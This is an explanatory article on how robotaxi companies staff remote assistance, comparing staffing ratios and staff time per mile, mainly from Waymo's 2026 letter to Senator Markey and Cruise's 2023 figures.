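# Remote assistance staffing for driverless robotaxi fleets

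## What remote assistants do and what a staffing ratio counts

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives, with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who work in offices, some of them on another continent, and help when the software cannot interpret a scene. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles what these people do. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), describes them as giving guidance, approvals and clarifications, generally without controlling the steering, brakes or accelerator. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the work at Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, to the advice a dispatcher gives a human trucker. Waymo calls its remote assistants agents, Zoox calls them tacticians, and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company,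 called them advisors.

### One request

A driverless car may reach roadworks where the cones are set out in an odd pattern, and its software cannot tell whether they close a lane or only shift it. In the example in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car sends a remote assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant views live feeds from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, rewinds the video if the last few seconds would help, and answers. The software keeps control of the car throughout. It uses the answer as one more input alongside its sensor readings and chooses the path.

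Some answers influence the car's choice more than others. An assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or in the hardest cases draw a path for the software to evaluate. In one of Waymo's examples, the car is on a narrow, blocked street and a truck needs to get past. The software does not normally route the car over private driveways, so the assistant guides it to make more room than it otherwise would.

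The software can also reject or delay a suggestion. In a letter to Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, points to a filmed example, which the company chose. The software detected a cyclist about to enter the suggested path, so the car held back. Once the road had cleared, the car reversed to make space, then merged again when the assistant proposed it. Markey's office counters with a school-bus case in which a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer.

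According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's system sends each request to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant then returns to a common pool, so no one is assigned particular cars. Waymo's cars send requests even when the software could confidently proceed, and McNamara says the software resolves the vast majority before a human answers.

At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car typically stops or slows to a crawl, then sends a request with a proposed plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. A request at Waymo, by contrast, may take up nobody's time, so the number of requests is a poor basis for comparing companies. Sessions, the periods in which an assistant is connected to a particular vehicle, are closer to what staff spend their day on, but people still confuse the two terms. When Markey asked how often companies invoke sessions, McNamara took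 him to mean requests.

### Advice and driving in the standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to what is on the road. It does not include choosing the destination.

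SAE sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the ADS also handles its own failures without needing anyone to intervene, within a limited set of conditions such as one mapped city. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

A driverless car's last resort in a failure is to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder, but the definition also allows it to stop in its lane, where it can block the vehicles behind it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on the limits of stopping as a safety measure, reviews incidents in which first responders had to contact the remote assistants or disable the self-driving system by hand.

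Sections 3.23 and 3.24 of J3016 distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance is "event-driven" information or advice from a distant human that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip when the ADS cannot manage a situation. The ADS performs the whole driving task throughout. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task from a distance in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS on how the car moves. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently.

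The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program under SAE's umbrella, built on this in its *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a three-step process in which the vehicle collects data, a trigger occurs and the assistant responds. In the worked example, temporary lane lines at a construction site lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive, and the assistant confirms that it may. The consortium treats remote assistance as separate from monitoring, dispatch, customer support and remote driving.

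It also holds that remote assistance is not safety-critical, meaning that the assistant is not expected to notice a danger and step in. The British standards body likewise excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance (BSI, 2023).

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, thinks the distinction between advising a car and driving it will break down. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he says an assistant may have to decide whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, whether the car can enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction, or whether it can move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. His test is whether the remote person's decision can harm road users, regardless of the equipment they use, and by that test much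 of the "advice" is delegated driving.

The industry's reply is that the ADS checks each answer against its own sensors. That is a good reply when an assistant draws a path through a cyclist. It is weaker when the software could not read a traffic signal, because the software sent the request when its sensor data was inconclusive and may have little to check the answer against.

Some remote assistance tools come close to remote driving. Waymo has one that a specially trained assistant could use to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. McNamara writes that nobody has used it outside training, and he does not count it as remote driving. Tesla goes further, according to Karen Steakley, who wrote to Markey for the company that staff may take direct control as a last resort when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10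 mph. Under SAE's definition, even a brief takeover of this kind is remote driving.

### Watching and answering

The definitions distinguish between watching continuously for trouble, in order to act before it does harm, and answering when called. SAE International calls the readiness to notice a call "receptivity" and treats it as separate from monitoring. It gives the example that someone who becomes aware of a telephone ringing was not necessarily monitoring the telephone.

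An operator who supervises a moving car has to watch it continuously, because the need to act can arise at any second and a glance at a second car takes attention from the first. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes remote control this way, with an operator who supervises continuously and can overrule the automated driving system. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of control screens for remote operators, lists the maximum number of vehicles per operator and the burden of switching between them as open questions. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that a remote operator for every vehicle has no cost advantage over a driver on board except lower wages.

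Remote assistants can share requests from a whole fleet because each car needs help only intermittently. A car that needs one minute of help an hour leaves fifty-nine minutes for other cars, and any assistant in a common pool can respond. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight for the whole journey, whereas Waymo's staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

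Besides being short, calls must also be able to wait. If two cars request help in the same minute and only one assistant is free, one car has to wait, which is tolerable only if it can keep itself safe in the meantime. A Level 4 vehicle can do this. Interiano writes that Aurora's safety requirements allow for a specialist who never responds, in which case the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. SAE also provides for Level 3 vehicles with a remote human as the fallback, but that person must respond quickly because the ADS may keep driving for only several seconds after its request.

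Markey's office sees the same design as a sign of dependence, arguing that a car relies on its remote staff if it pulls over whenever it loses the connection. This is true in one sense, because such a car may be safe without help and still not finish the trip.

Under escalation-only oversight, a human acts only when the car requests help, so nobody is watching a car that sends no request. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent calls may be a concern for economies of scale but not for safety. He saw the danger in a vehicle that should have called but is "driving confused without realizing it". This kind of oversight therefore works only when the system can detect its own trouble.

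### One fleet, four ratios

Remote assistants each serve many cars, so companies and journalists publish ratios of cars to staff. These ratios often count different things. The staff figure may count everyone employed as a remote assistant, only those on duty at one moment, or all operations workers, including cleaners. The vehicle figure may count all cars owned, only those in service, or only those moving.

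A hypothetical company has a fleet of 100 robotaxis. On a weekday afternoon, 75 are in service and 25 are being charged, washed or repaired. Of the 75 in service, 50 are driving and 25 are parked, waiting for a rider. Five remote assistants are on duty. Keeping five on duty day and night takes 840 hours of work a week, which the company divides among 25 assistants at about 34 hours each. Including mechanics, cleaners, roadside crews and customer support, the company has 125 operations employees.

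| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 owned | 5 assistants on duty | 20 |
| 50 driving | 5 assistants on duty | 10 |
| 75 in service | 25 assistants employed | 3 |
| 100 owned | 125 operations workers | 0.8 |

All four figures are correct. A company that wants to show how well its cars drive without help would publish 20, while a critic who wants to show how much labour a driverless taxi requires could publish 0.8.

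The fleet ratio is all vehicles owned divided by the remote assistants on duty at one moment, which is 20 for the imaginary fleet. Outsiders can compute this ratio most easily because companies often announce the size of their fleets. Futurism did so for Waymo, dividing 3,000 vehicles by about 70 assistants to get one person for "41 or so" (the quotient is nearer 43). However, every car parked in the depot makes the ratio look better. The number of vehicles in motion per assistant, 10 in the same example, is a better guide to each person's workload because charging cars seldom need help. This number varies with the time of day. If ten of the imaginary cars are driving at four in the morning and five assistants are still on duty, it is two.

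Assistants counted as on duty also do different jobs. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the company's total includes a response team that handles collisions and talks to the police. So not every assistant on duty could answer the question about the cones.

### Staff time per mile

Dividing on-duty assistant time by the miles the fleet drives in the same period avoids several of these problems. With five assistants on duty at all times, the imaginary fleet uses 120 assistant-hours a day. Suppose 50 cars drive for eighteen hours and 10 cars drive for the six hours of night, at an average of 12.5 mph. The fleet then drives 12,000 miles in 960 vehicle-hours, so staff time is 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, per mile. A human taxi driver at the same speed would spend 288 seconds on each mile.

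The measure is closely related to vehicles in motion per assistant. If *m* is that ratio averaged over the whole day (960 vehicle-hours over 120 assistant-hours, so 8) and *v* is the average speed, then

$$\text{staff time per mile} = \frac{1}{m \times v} = \frac{1}{8 \times 12.5} = 0.01 \text{ hours}$$

If a second company has 100 cars and five assistants on duty but drives half the miles, its fleet ratio is still 20 cars per assistant, and its staff time is 72 seconds per mile.

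Staff time per mile is also easier to calculate from public information. Headcounts on duty and fleet mileage sometimes become public, whereas Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. But staff time per mile includes the time that assistants spend waiting. If the five assistants are in sessions for a quarter of their shift, the cars receive 9 seconds of actual help per mile, and the other 27 seconds are waiting time. The average number of busy assistants, which queueing theory calls the offered load, is then 1.25. Idle time allows assistants to answer quickly, so a lower staff time per mile is not automatically better.

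Fleet speed and size also distort the measure. A fleet that moves onto freeways will show less staff time per mile even if its cars need as much help per hour as before. A fleet of three cars with one person on the night shift will show a very high figure. A weekly average hides the worst hour. A company could average 36 seconds of staff time per mile and still be short of people on an evening when half its cars request help at once.

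## Waymo in 2026: about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles in six cities, according to a ten-page letter McNamara sent to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026. Until that month, nobody outside the company could work out how its remote staff compared with its fleet. Markey (2026) had written to Waymo's chief executives on 3 February that the industry had published little about remote staff, not even whether they worked in the United States. At a Senate hearing the next day, in testimony that went viral (Hawkins, 2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of them worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Futurism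 adds that Peña would not say how many there were.

### How a request moves through the pool

McNamara calls the common pool the "work assignment pool". It contains the agents who are logged in and free, and each request goes to one who is certified for that type of request. An agent's account opens only the tools for which the agent has passed the certification tests, and agents have no access to the system that enforces this.

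While the agent reviews the scene, the ADS keeps driving or stays stopped, and it may resolve the question before the agent does. McNamara puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including sending the data both ways and the agent's time to review the scene and enter a response. The median one-way latency, the time data takes to travel between car and agent, is about 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In a five-second exchange, the network would account for 6 to 10 percent of the wait. The rest would be the time it takes to find an agent and for the agent to look at the scene and decide.

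An agent's answer is always slightly out of date when it arrives. A car moving at 25 mph covers about nine feet in 250 milliseconds and more than 180 feet in five seconds. The safeguard is that the ADS can reject a suggestion, and McNamara writes that Waymo tests this ability in every software release.

Once the car proceeds, the agent goes back into the pool. A tired agent can log out, and the system immediately removes them from the pool and reassigns their tasks. If a center has an outage, the system moves its work to another. If the connection to a car becomes too slow, agents have instructions to escalate, and the ADS looks for a place to pull over.

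The pool has a drawback that McNamara does not discuss. An agent sees each car for a few seconds and then gets a different one. If the same car sends three requests in ten minutes, three people may answer them, and each may think the car is operating normally. Waymo's tools may well show an agent the car's earlier requests, but the company has not described such a feature.

### Certificates, shifts and the Event Response Team

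The most senior agents form the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States. Its members handle collisions, deal with the police, talk to the rider, collect the data that regulators require and arrange towing. Only they can use the tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph.

When the ADS detects a collision, it alerts an operator to confirm the collision and pulls over whether or not anyone does. Waymo designed these alerts to arrive in about 100 milliseconds, which is shorter than the median latency to any of its centers. McNamara does not explain the difference, but it may be because an alert is much smaller than live video.

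New agents attend lectures on how the ADS works, shadow experienced colleagues, practice on replays of real events, and then work on the live tools under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it alone, and all agents recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate immediately and gets it back after remedial training. Team leads coach their agents monthly, using a sample of past answers.

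Waymo measures agents by correctness and handling time, which can conflict. An agent who takes ten more seconds over a strange signal will probably be right more often and will also keep the next car waiting. The threat of immediate decertification should push agents toward caution, but McNamara gives neither a target time nor an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how Waymo weighs speed against accuracy.

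McNamara's example shifts run from 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM, so each lasts nine hours and overlaps the next by one. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or roughly 290 to 350 agents working 34 to 40 hours each. That total is an estimate, because McNamara gives only the number on duty. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives 70 as the total workforce, reporting that Waymo "employs only 70 remote assistant agents". If each worked a 40-hour week, only about 17 would be on duty at any moment.

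### What the TÜV SÜD audit examined

Waymo's main independent evidence for the quality of this operation is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. According to Waymo's announcement (2025), TÜV SÜD reviewed two programs over several months. One was Waymo's safety case, its formal, evidence-based argument that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver. The other was remote assistance, which the auditors compared with the AVSC best practice.

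For remote assistance, the auditors examined training and how staff applied it, and spent several days watching operations on site. McNamara adds that they looked at cybersecurity and whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC document.

The audit is useful evidence that agents receive the training Waymo describes and do not drive the cars, but much weaker evidence about whether there are enough of them. Neither Waymo's announcement nor McNamara's letter, in describing what the auditors examined, mentions staffing levels, how quickly agents answer when many cars call at once, or how often their answers are wrong. A month after the announcement, a blackout in San Francisco produced more requests than the agents could answer promptly.

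The AVSC document also assumes that remote assistance is not safety-critical, so an auditor who checks a company against it does not have to ask how often a wrong answer puts someone in danger, which is the question Koopman would ask first. McNamara mentions a visit to "a Remote Assistance facility" without saying which of the four, so the auditors may not have visited either center in the Philippines.

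### Working out the ratios

In *Advice, not control*, Waymo reports that its vehicles drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Outsiders need the mileage to compare staffing with distance driven as well as fleet size.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet ratio | 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents | about 43 |
| Fleet miles per hour of the week | 4,000,000 ÷ 168 | about 23,800 |
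| Vehicles in motion | 23,800 ÷ 25 mph, or ÷ 15 mph | 950 to 1,600 |
| Vehicles in motion per agent | 950 to 1,600 ÷ 70 | 14 to 23 |
| Staff time per mile | 70 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 23,800 | about 10.6 seconds |
| Staff time per ride | 70 × 168 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 400,000 | about 106 seconds |

Waymo has about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, but on average only a third to a half of them are moving, so the ratio overstates each agent's workload by a factor of two to three. A human driver averaging 15 to 25 mph would spend 144 to 240 seconds on each mile, so Waymo uses 4 to 7 percent as much remote staff time per mile as a taxi company uses driver time. This comparison excludes other staff, such as mechanics and cleaners.

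McNamara does not give an average speed, so 15 to 25 mph is a guess for city traffic with some faster roads, including stops at red lights. Staff time per mile depends on the weekly mileage, not the speed, and Waymo gives that mileage only as "over" four million. At 4.5 million miles a week, staff time would be 9.4 seconds per mile.

The calculation also uses 70 as the average number of agents on duty over the whole week. McNamara writes that Waymo plans staffing by city and time of day, which suggests that the number varies, but he gives a single figure for "any given time". If 70 agents are on duty at all hours, and twice as many cars as average are on the road on a Friday evening, each agent has 27 to 45 moving cars to support that evening.

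The largest uncertainty is what the 70 people do. They include agents who check for litter and the Event Response Team, whose members may be on the phone to a police officer or a tow company. McNamara does not say how many of the 70 are certified to answer questions about the road. If 50 were, the figures would be 19 to 32 moving vehicles per agent and 7.6 seconds per mile. So 10.6 seconds per mile is better read as an upper limit on the staff time spent on driving questions, and only Waymo knows how much lower the true figure is.

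News reports have mostly used the number to judge whether the cars really drive themselves. Futurism cited the fleet ratio as support for Waymo's claim that the software is in control the vast majority of the time. The ratio does support that claim, since 70 people could not steer a thousand or more moving cars, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help or what happens when they have to wait for it. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* describes the 70 people as overseeing the fleet, which overstates their role because they act only when called.

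### Newer fleet counts and an old staff count

The fleet has grown since February, but Waymo does not appear to have updated the staff figure. Jalopnik later reported over 3,800 vehicles but still cited February's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles. In October, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimated the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and described plans for service in ten other countries.

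If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in October, its ratio would have risen to between 57 and 64 vehicles per agent. If it had kept the February ratio, it would have needed 93 to 105 agents. Both are plausible, but the first would suggest that each car needs less help than it did in February, and the second that it needs about as much. Dividing the current fleet by 70 assumes the first case, which is more flattering to Waymo.

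Jalopnik also reports that each of Waymo's depots, where contractors park, charge and clean the cars, has about 70 workers. A single depot may therefore have as many workers as Waymo has remote agents on duty worldwide, although the depot figure probably covers all shifts.

On 17 November Waymo said it had stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States after a California regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). This should lower the cars' average speed, so the same mileage will take more hours. At 15 mph instead of 25, it takes two-thirds more. If the need for help depends on hours on the road rather than miles, each mile will then require more staff time even with no change in the software.

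### What Waymo kept confidential

McNamara declined to answer three of Markey's questions in full, calling the details confidential business information. In one, Markey asked how often the cars use remote assistance and how often the human's input changes what the car was going to do. In another, he asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. In the third, he asked for internal policies, including the ratio of operators to vehicles.

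Waymo's decision to keep its ratio of vehicles to agents confidential looks odd, because the same letter gives about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo presumably has more useful ratios that it does not want competitors to see, such as the number of cars in service per certified agent at the busiest hour.

Several other answers are incomplete. McNamara gave median latencies when Markey asked for the worst case, and the staffing split between the two countries when Markey asked how many people work at each location. The full time from request to answer matters most when a car is waiting at an intersection, but McNamara said only that it was "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case.

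He says he withheld the frequency of requests because it would show competitors how quickly Waymo's engineering is improving and how it plans to grow. He also argues that the raw number is not material to judging the ADS, because many of the cars' requests turn out to be unnecessary. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw number alone, but Waymo could meet it by also publishing the number of requests that agents answered.

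Waymo withheld the number of sessions per ride, but the staffing figures set an upper limit. There are 106 seconds of agent time for each ride. If a session takes 20 seconds, agents could handle at most about five sessions per ride, and only if all 70 answered driving questions without a pause. If they are busy a third of the time, they could handle fewer than two. The true number could be far lower, and the public figures don't set a minimum.

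### Do the cars need less help, and do they help themselves?

McNamara writes that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Both claims bear on how many agents Waymo will need.

He gives no figures, starting date or city for the first claim. It is plausible, since Waymo can use its logs to find the situations in which its cars most often request help and work on those. Samuel Wempe, Motional's head of government relations, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of the company's remote interactions in 2022, and that better lane changing has reduced this to about 6 percent. This is evidence that software can learn to handle one kind of problem, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

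Total requests can grow even if requests per mile fall. A fleet that doubles its mileage while its rate per mile drops by 30 percent sends 40 percent more requests. Expansion may also slow the decline in the rate. By August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, and they kept running into situations they had no script for. The rate could fall in every city and still rise for the fleet as a whole if enough of the new miles were in unfamiliar places.

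McNamara gives no percentage for how often the ADS resolves its question before an agent answers. He writes that it does so "most of the time", that "a significant portion" of requests lead to no advice, and that the ADS settles "a vast majority" before an agent answers. All three statements can be true, but only if the share is high.

The share of questions that the ADS resolves before an agent answers also depends on how fast the agents are, not only on the software. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all open questions resolve themselves every four seconds, as a truck moves off or the car gets a better view. The ADS would resolve 50 percent of questions first if agents took four seconds to answer, and 88 percent if they took twelve. A company could therefore raise the share by cutting staff, so a high figure is not by itself evidence that cars rarely need people.

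The cars relied on agents to resolve at least one type of request. On 30 January, less than three weeks before McNamara's letter, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its ride service, that cars asking for confirmation at a traffic light without power "wait until their requests are addressed by RA agents". Waymo says agents usually respond promptly. During the December blackout, requests far exceeded the usual volume and responses slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections.

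Both accounts can be true. Confirmations at dark signals are probably a tiny share of requests on an ordinary day, so the ADS can resolve the vast majority without help and still need a person for these. The requests it cannot resolve matter most for staffing, because they hold up a car until someone is free, and an average over all requests hides them.

California defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In the same filing, Waymo argues that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop. That is probably right, and it would apply equally to any published count of sessions. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the stoppages for the day of the blackout, but maintained its claim that the same data in its quarterly reports is confidential.

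### The agents in the Philippines

Waymo runs four centers, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The American half includes the entire Event Response Team, so most of the remaining agents are in the Philippines and may well answer most of the routine requests. McNamara says the agents in the Philippines do not handle the most complex emergencies, but does not say which certificates they hold.

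Members of both parties opposed the use of remote staff overseas. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate the practice, citing road safety and national security. The department said it would respond to him, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The report Markey's office published at the end of March singled out Waymo as the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas.

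The dispute is partly about delay. Markey's office notes that latency is two-thirds higher to the overseas centers than to the domestic ones, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. McNamara replies that the network route matters more than physical distance, and that the two American centers have the same latency though they are more than 1,000 miles apart. His example shows little about connections across the Pacific, where Waymo's own latency figure is higher. But the difference is only a tenth of a second each way, in an exchange that takes several seconds. An agent in Arizona who picks up a request one second later adds more delay than the distance to Manila does. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, and the 300-millisecond figure is for remote driving,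 which is a different job.

The concern about overseas agents' knowledge of American roads is harder to dismiss. They need a Philippine driver's license rather than an American one, and Markey's office argues that traffic rules differ between the two countries. McNamara answers that these agents must have a clean driving record and reach level B2 in English, roughly upper intermediate, and that they learn the local road rules and pass tests for each type of request. Those tests may be a better check than a general driving exam taken years ago, but nobody outside Waymo knows how hard they are. In the Austin school-bus error, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer, a mistake that knowledge of American traffic law should prevent. Markey's office asks whether that assistant held an American license but does not know the answer.

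Markey's office warns that foreign law might govern the overseas centers in place of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. McNamara describes encrypted connections, company devices with hardware-based login and a ban on personal electronics on the operations floor. These measures protect the connections and the building but don't resolve which country's law applies. McNamara also writes that outside vendors help supervise the overseas agents, under Waymo's direct supervision, so the chain of responsibility includes at least one more company.

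Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe as a combination. Waymo's crash record is relevant because the cars had remote assistants at the time. McNamara reports that over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Futurism notes that critics dispute such comparisons. Even if the figure is right, it is an average over both countries' agents, so it cannot show whether one group gives worse answers. Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample of the answers, so it could probably compare the error rates of its four centers, but it has not published them.

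## Cruise in 2023: one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless service in its other cities within days, and General Motors ended its robotaxi work in December 2024. Cruise's figures are still useful because the company revealed how often its cars requested remote assistance. All seven companies Markey questioned in 2026 withheld that number.

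### How the figures came out

On 3 November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to two people familiar with the operation. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied two days later on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that advisors were assisting the cars "2-4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments".

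CNBC then questioned Cruise, and a spokesperson said that a driverless car started a session every four to five miles, rather than every 2.5 (CNBC article reprinted in Newsio, 2023). Advisors answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, and there was roughly one advisor for every 15 to 20 driverless cars on the road. New advisors trained for two weeks before they started.

Vogt mainly objected to the idea that staff "intervened" each time. He wrote that the Times figure counted how often cars started a session, which they often did before they were certain they needed help. Many cars then solved the problem before an advisor looked. In many other sessions, the advisor confirmed within seconds that the car could proceed, and some took longer because the advisor had to guide the car through a difficult spot. Cruise's count therefore includes some sessions that took no advisor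 time, which Waymo would count only as requests.

The claim that advisors answered nearly every session within three seconds is hard to reconcile with the claim that the cars solved many of their problems before anyone looked. Three seconds gave the cars very little time. Cruise may have counted a session as answered once the system had connected an advisor, even if the advisor had not yet studied the scene.

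### Why both staffing figures can be true

One advisor for every 15 to 20 cars is 0.05 to 0.07 advisors per car, less than a twentieth of the Times figure of 1.5 workers per car. The Times counted everyone Cruise employed in operations, while Cruise counted only the advisors on duty at one moment. Some commentators mistook all 1.5 workers for remote operators and concluded that each car needed more than one person helping it remotely.

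At 40 hours a week each, 1.5 operations workers per car provide 60 hours of work per car each week. If a car drove all 168 hours of the week and shared an advisor with 15 to 20 cars in total, its share of the advisor's time would be 8.4 to 11.2 hours. Advisors would therefore account for at most 14 to 19 percent of the operations hours, and less if the car spent part of the night in a depot.

Other staff maintained the cars and dealt with problems on the road. Cruise (2024), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, describes some of their work and includes two investigations of the October crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car in the crash had 19 work orders in its first three and a half months, most of them to bring it into service. On the morning of the crash, the car requested a recalibration of its right front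 camera. Technicians cleaned its sensors, tested the calibration and closed the order seven hours after it opened. Field teams also fetched cars that had broken down, and support specialists drove to the scene of any serious incident.

### How long a session lasted and how busy the advisors were

Cruise gave the share of time spent in sessions and the distance between them, but not the length of a session. Calculating the length requires an average speed, which the company also did not give. Ten miles an hour is a reasonable guess for San Francisco, given its traffic lights, and repeating the calculation at 15 mph shows how much the result depends on that guess.

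| Measure | Calculation | At 10 mph | At 15 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between sessions | 4.5 miles ÷ speed | 27 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average session | 2 to 4% of that time | 32 to 65 seconds | 22 to 43 seconds |
| Session time per mile | 2 to 4% of the time to drive a mile | 7 to 14 seconds | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Staff time per mile | time to drive a mile ÷ 20 or 15 cars | 18 to 24 seconds | 12 to 16 seconds |
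| Share of time each advisor is busy | 15 × 2% to 20 × 4% | 30 to 80% | 30 to 80% |

An average of 32 to 65 seconds means some sessions were much longer than the quick confirmations Vogt described. If half the sessions took five seconds, the other half must have averaged one to two minutes. The long sessions matter most for staffing because each one makes an advisor unavailable for minutes at a time.

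The last row does not depend on speed, but its range is wide, and the answering times suggest that the upper end is too high. Under the standard queueing formula, with 200 cars on the road and ten advisors each busy 80 percent of the time, more than a third of calls would wait longer than three seconds. Cruise reported that fewer than 2 percent did, so either its advisors were busy for much less than 80 percent of their shifts or "answered" in the company's figures did not mean that a person was looking.

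Two hundred cars on the road would start about 440 sessions an hour, and up to nine of those, or 2 percent, would wait longer than three seconds. Cruise did not say how long those waits lasted.

Waymo's 2026 ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent covers its whole fleet, while Cruise counted only cars on the road. The comparable estimate for Waymo is 14 to 23 vehicles in motion per agent, almost the same as Cruise's ratio. Waymo uses about 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile, less than Cruise did, partly because its cars probably drive faster on average. At 15 mph, Cruise would have used 12 to 16 seconds per mile. Since some of Waymo's agents do other work, its cars probably did need less help with driving, but the gap is much smaller than the published ratios suggest.

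### Low cost or hidden dependence?

Vogt wrote that sessions already took up so little of the cars' time that reducing them further would not save much money. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an advisor costs the company $30 an hour. Shared among 15 to 20 cars, that is $1.50 to $2 per car per hour, or 15 to 20 cents a mile at 10 mph, while a taxi driver at the same wage would cost $3 a mile. At that rate, even if all 400 cars had run around the clock, the advisors would have cost Cruise $5 million to $7 million a year. General Motors lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, so halving the number of sessions would have made no noticeable difference to the loss.

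His critics were asking instead whether the cars could really drive themselves. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* described the assistance center as "helping out pretty much all the time". That is true of the center as a whole, since 200 cars would keep four to eight sessions open at any moment, but not of any one car, which by Cruise's figures spent about a minute or less in a session every 27 minutes.

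The figures don't show how much the cars depended on this help. Without advisors, most cars would have carried on if nearly all the sessions were precautionary, but a typical car would have been stuck within nine miles if even half the sessions needed an answer. Vogt wrote that "many" sessions resolved themselves but gave no percentage. A high percentage would have been the best evidence for his case, so it's fair to wonder why he left it out.

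*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* sides with Cruise, arguing that calling for help a few times an hour is not a safety issue, as Koopman also held, and that it doesn't hurt the business. This is mostly right about the calls themselves, since a company could halve its call rate simply by making its cars less cautious. But the argument assumes that advisors give good answers, and Cruise published nothing about how often advisors were wrong.

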